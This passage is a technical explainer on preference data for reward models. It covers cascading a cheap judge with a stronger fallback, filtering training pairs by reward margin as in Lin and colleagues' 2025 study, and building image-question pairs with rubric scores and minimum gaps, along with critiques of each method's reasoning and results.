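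A weak first stage has to escalate most pairs to meet such a target. In a live test on 570 pairs, Jev alone scored 76.1%. Combining it with GPT-6 matched GPT-6's 90.2%, but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, found the same pattern with Claude Opus 5.5 as the fallback. On LLMBar, a test of instruction following, a strong decision model matched the fallback's 91.7% by escalating 17% of pairs. On JudgeBench, accuracy was 92.3% at 60% escalation, below the 94.4% for Opus alone.

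### Dropping close pairs from training data

A developer can discard doubtful pairs from training data without needing a fallback. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) filter pairs by their absolute margin, which they call the Preference Difference.

1. Train a reward model on all the pairs.
2. Use it to compute the margin of every training pair.
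3. Keep the pairs with the widest margins, between 40% and 90% of the total.
4. Train a new reward model on those pairs, and use it to train a language model.

The data were Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the finished language models' responses with the chosen responses in the test set. The table shows the best win rate for each kind of subset. The last row uses DPO, with margins calculated from its implicit rewards.

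| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest margins | Share kept by margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama-2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama-2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Lin and colleagues picked the best subset size after seeing the results, which inflates the results for both kinds of subset. With 512 test prompts the standard error is about two points, so the gains of 5 to 11 points over using all pairs are probably real.

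The gains are harder to explain, because the new reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the original one. However, they gave the chosen response a higher average probability, so their scores were further apart. Wider score gaps give the reward more weight relative to the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, which could explain part of the improvement in the first three rows.

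Lin and colleagues base their explanation on each pair having only one label. Let p be the share of people who would agree with that label and m the signed margin. The squared error from using one label instead of everyone's opinion is (1 − p)² × m². They average the two factors separately and conclude that wide margins reduce the error, because p is then close to 1. But the second factor grows with the margin. If p = σ(m), the product is zero at a margin of 0, peaks near 1.3 and then falls. This implies that a developer should drop pairs with middling margins, not the closest pairs, which add almost no error.

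A better argument for the filter is that labels on close pairs are often unreliable. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest margins, but less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained only on small-margin pairs scored below 50% on the test set.

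#### What the filtered data lose

A small margin can also mark a fine distinction that the first reward model hasn't learned. About half the pairs in RM-Bench Normal fall below WildReward's threshold of 0.2, and in many of them the two responses differ by one subtle factual error. A margin filter would remove these pairs from a training set even though their labels are correct. Lin and colleagues found that performance declined when they kept too little data and was generally best when they kept 50–60%. They suspect that the pairs left after heavier filtering taught an oversimplified preference.

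The filter can also keep wrong labels. The absolute margin doesn't depend on the label, so a pair can stay in even when the reward model strongly prefers the response labeled as worse. The hypothetical model from the first section ranks 240 of 1,000 pairs opposite to their labels, and 90 of those are among the 600 pairs with the widest margins. Filtering on the signed margin would remove all 240, including any correctly labeled pairs that could have corrected the model's errors.

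#### Building new pairs with a minimum margin

The risk is greater when the scoring model also determines which response is labeled as chosen, because its confident mistakes then become training labels. In the same example, the model would mark the wrong response as better in 15% of the 600 pairs kept.

*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) combines the margin with other checks. It builds pairs for a model that answers questions about images, and a judge scores each response against a checklist written for that question. A pair passes only if the chosen response satisfies nearly all the essential items, the rejected one clearly fails some, and the score gap exceeds a minimum. For each question, the method then takes the four passing pairs with the widest gaps, using no response more than twice.

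Training on these pairs raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 81.1% to 82.7%, while training on pairs filtered by final outcome lowered it to 75.8%. The two sets of pairs also differ in how the responses were scored, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the margin rules. The score is a weighted sum over checklist items that isn't divided by the total weight, so pairs from questions with long checklists can pass a fixed minimum gap more easily, even if they are no clearer.
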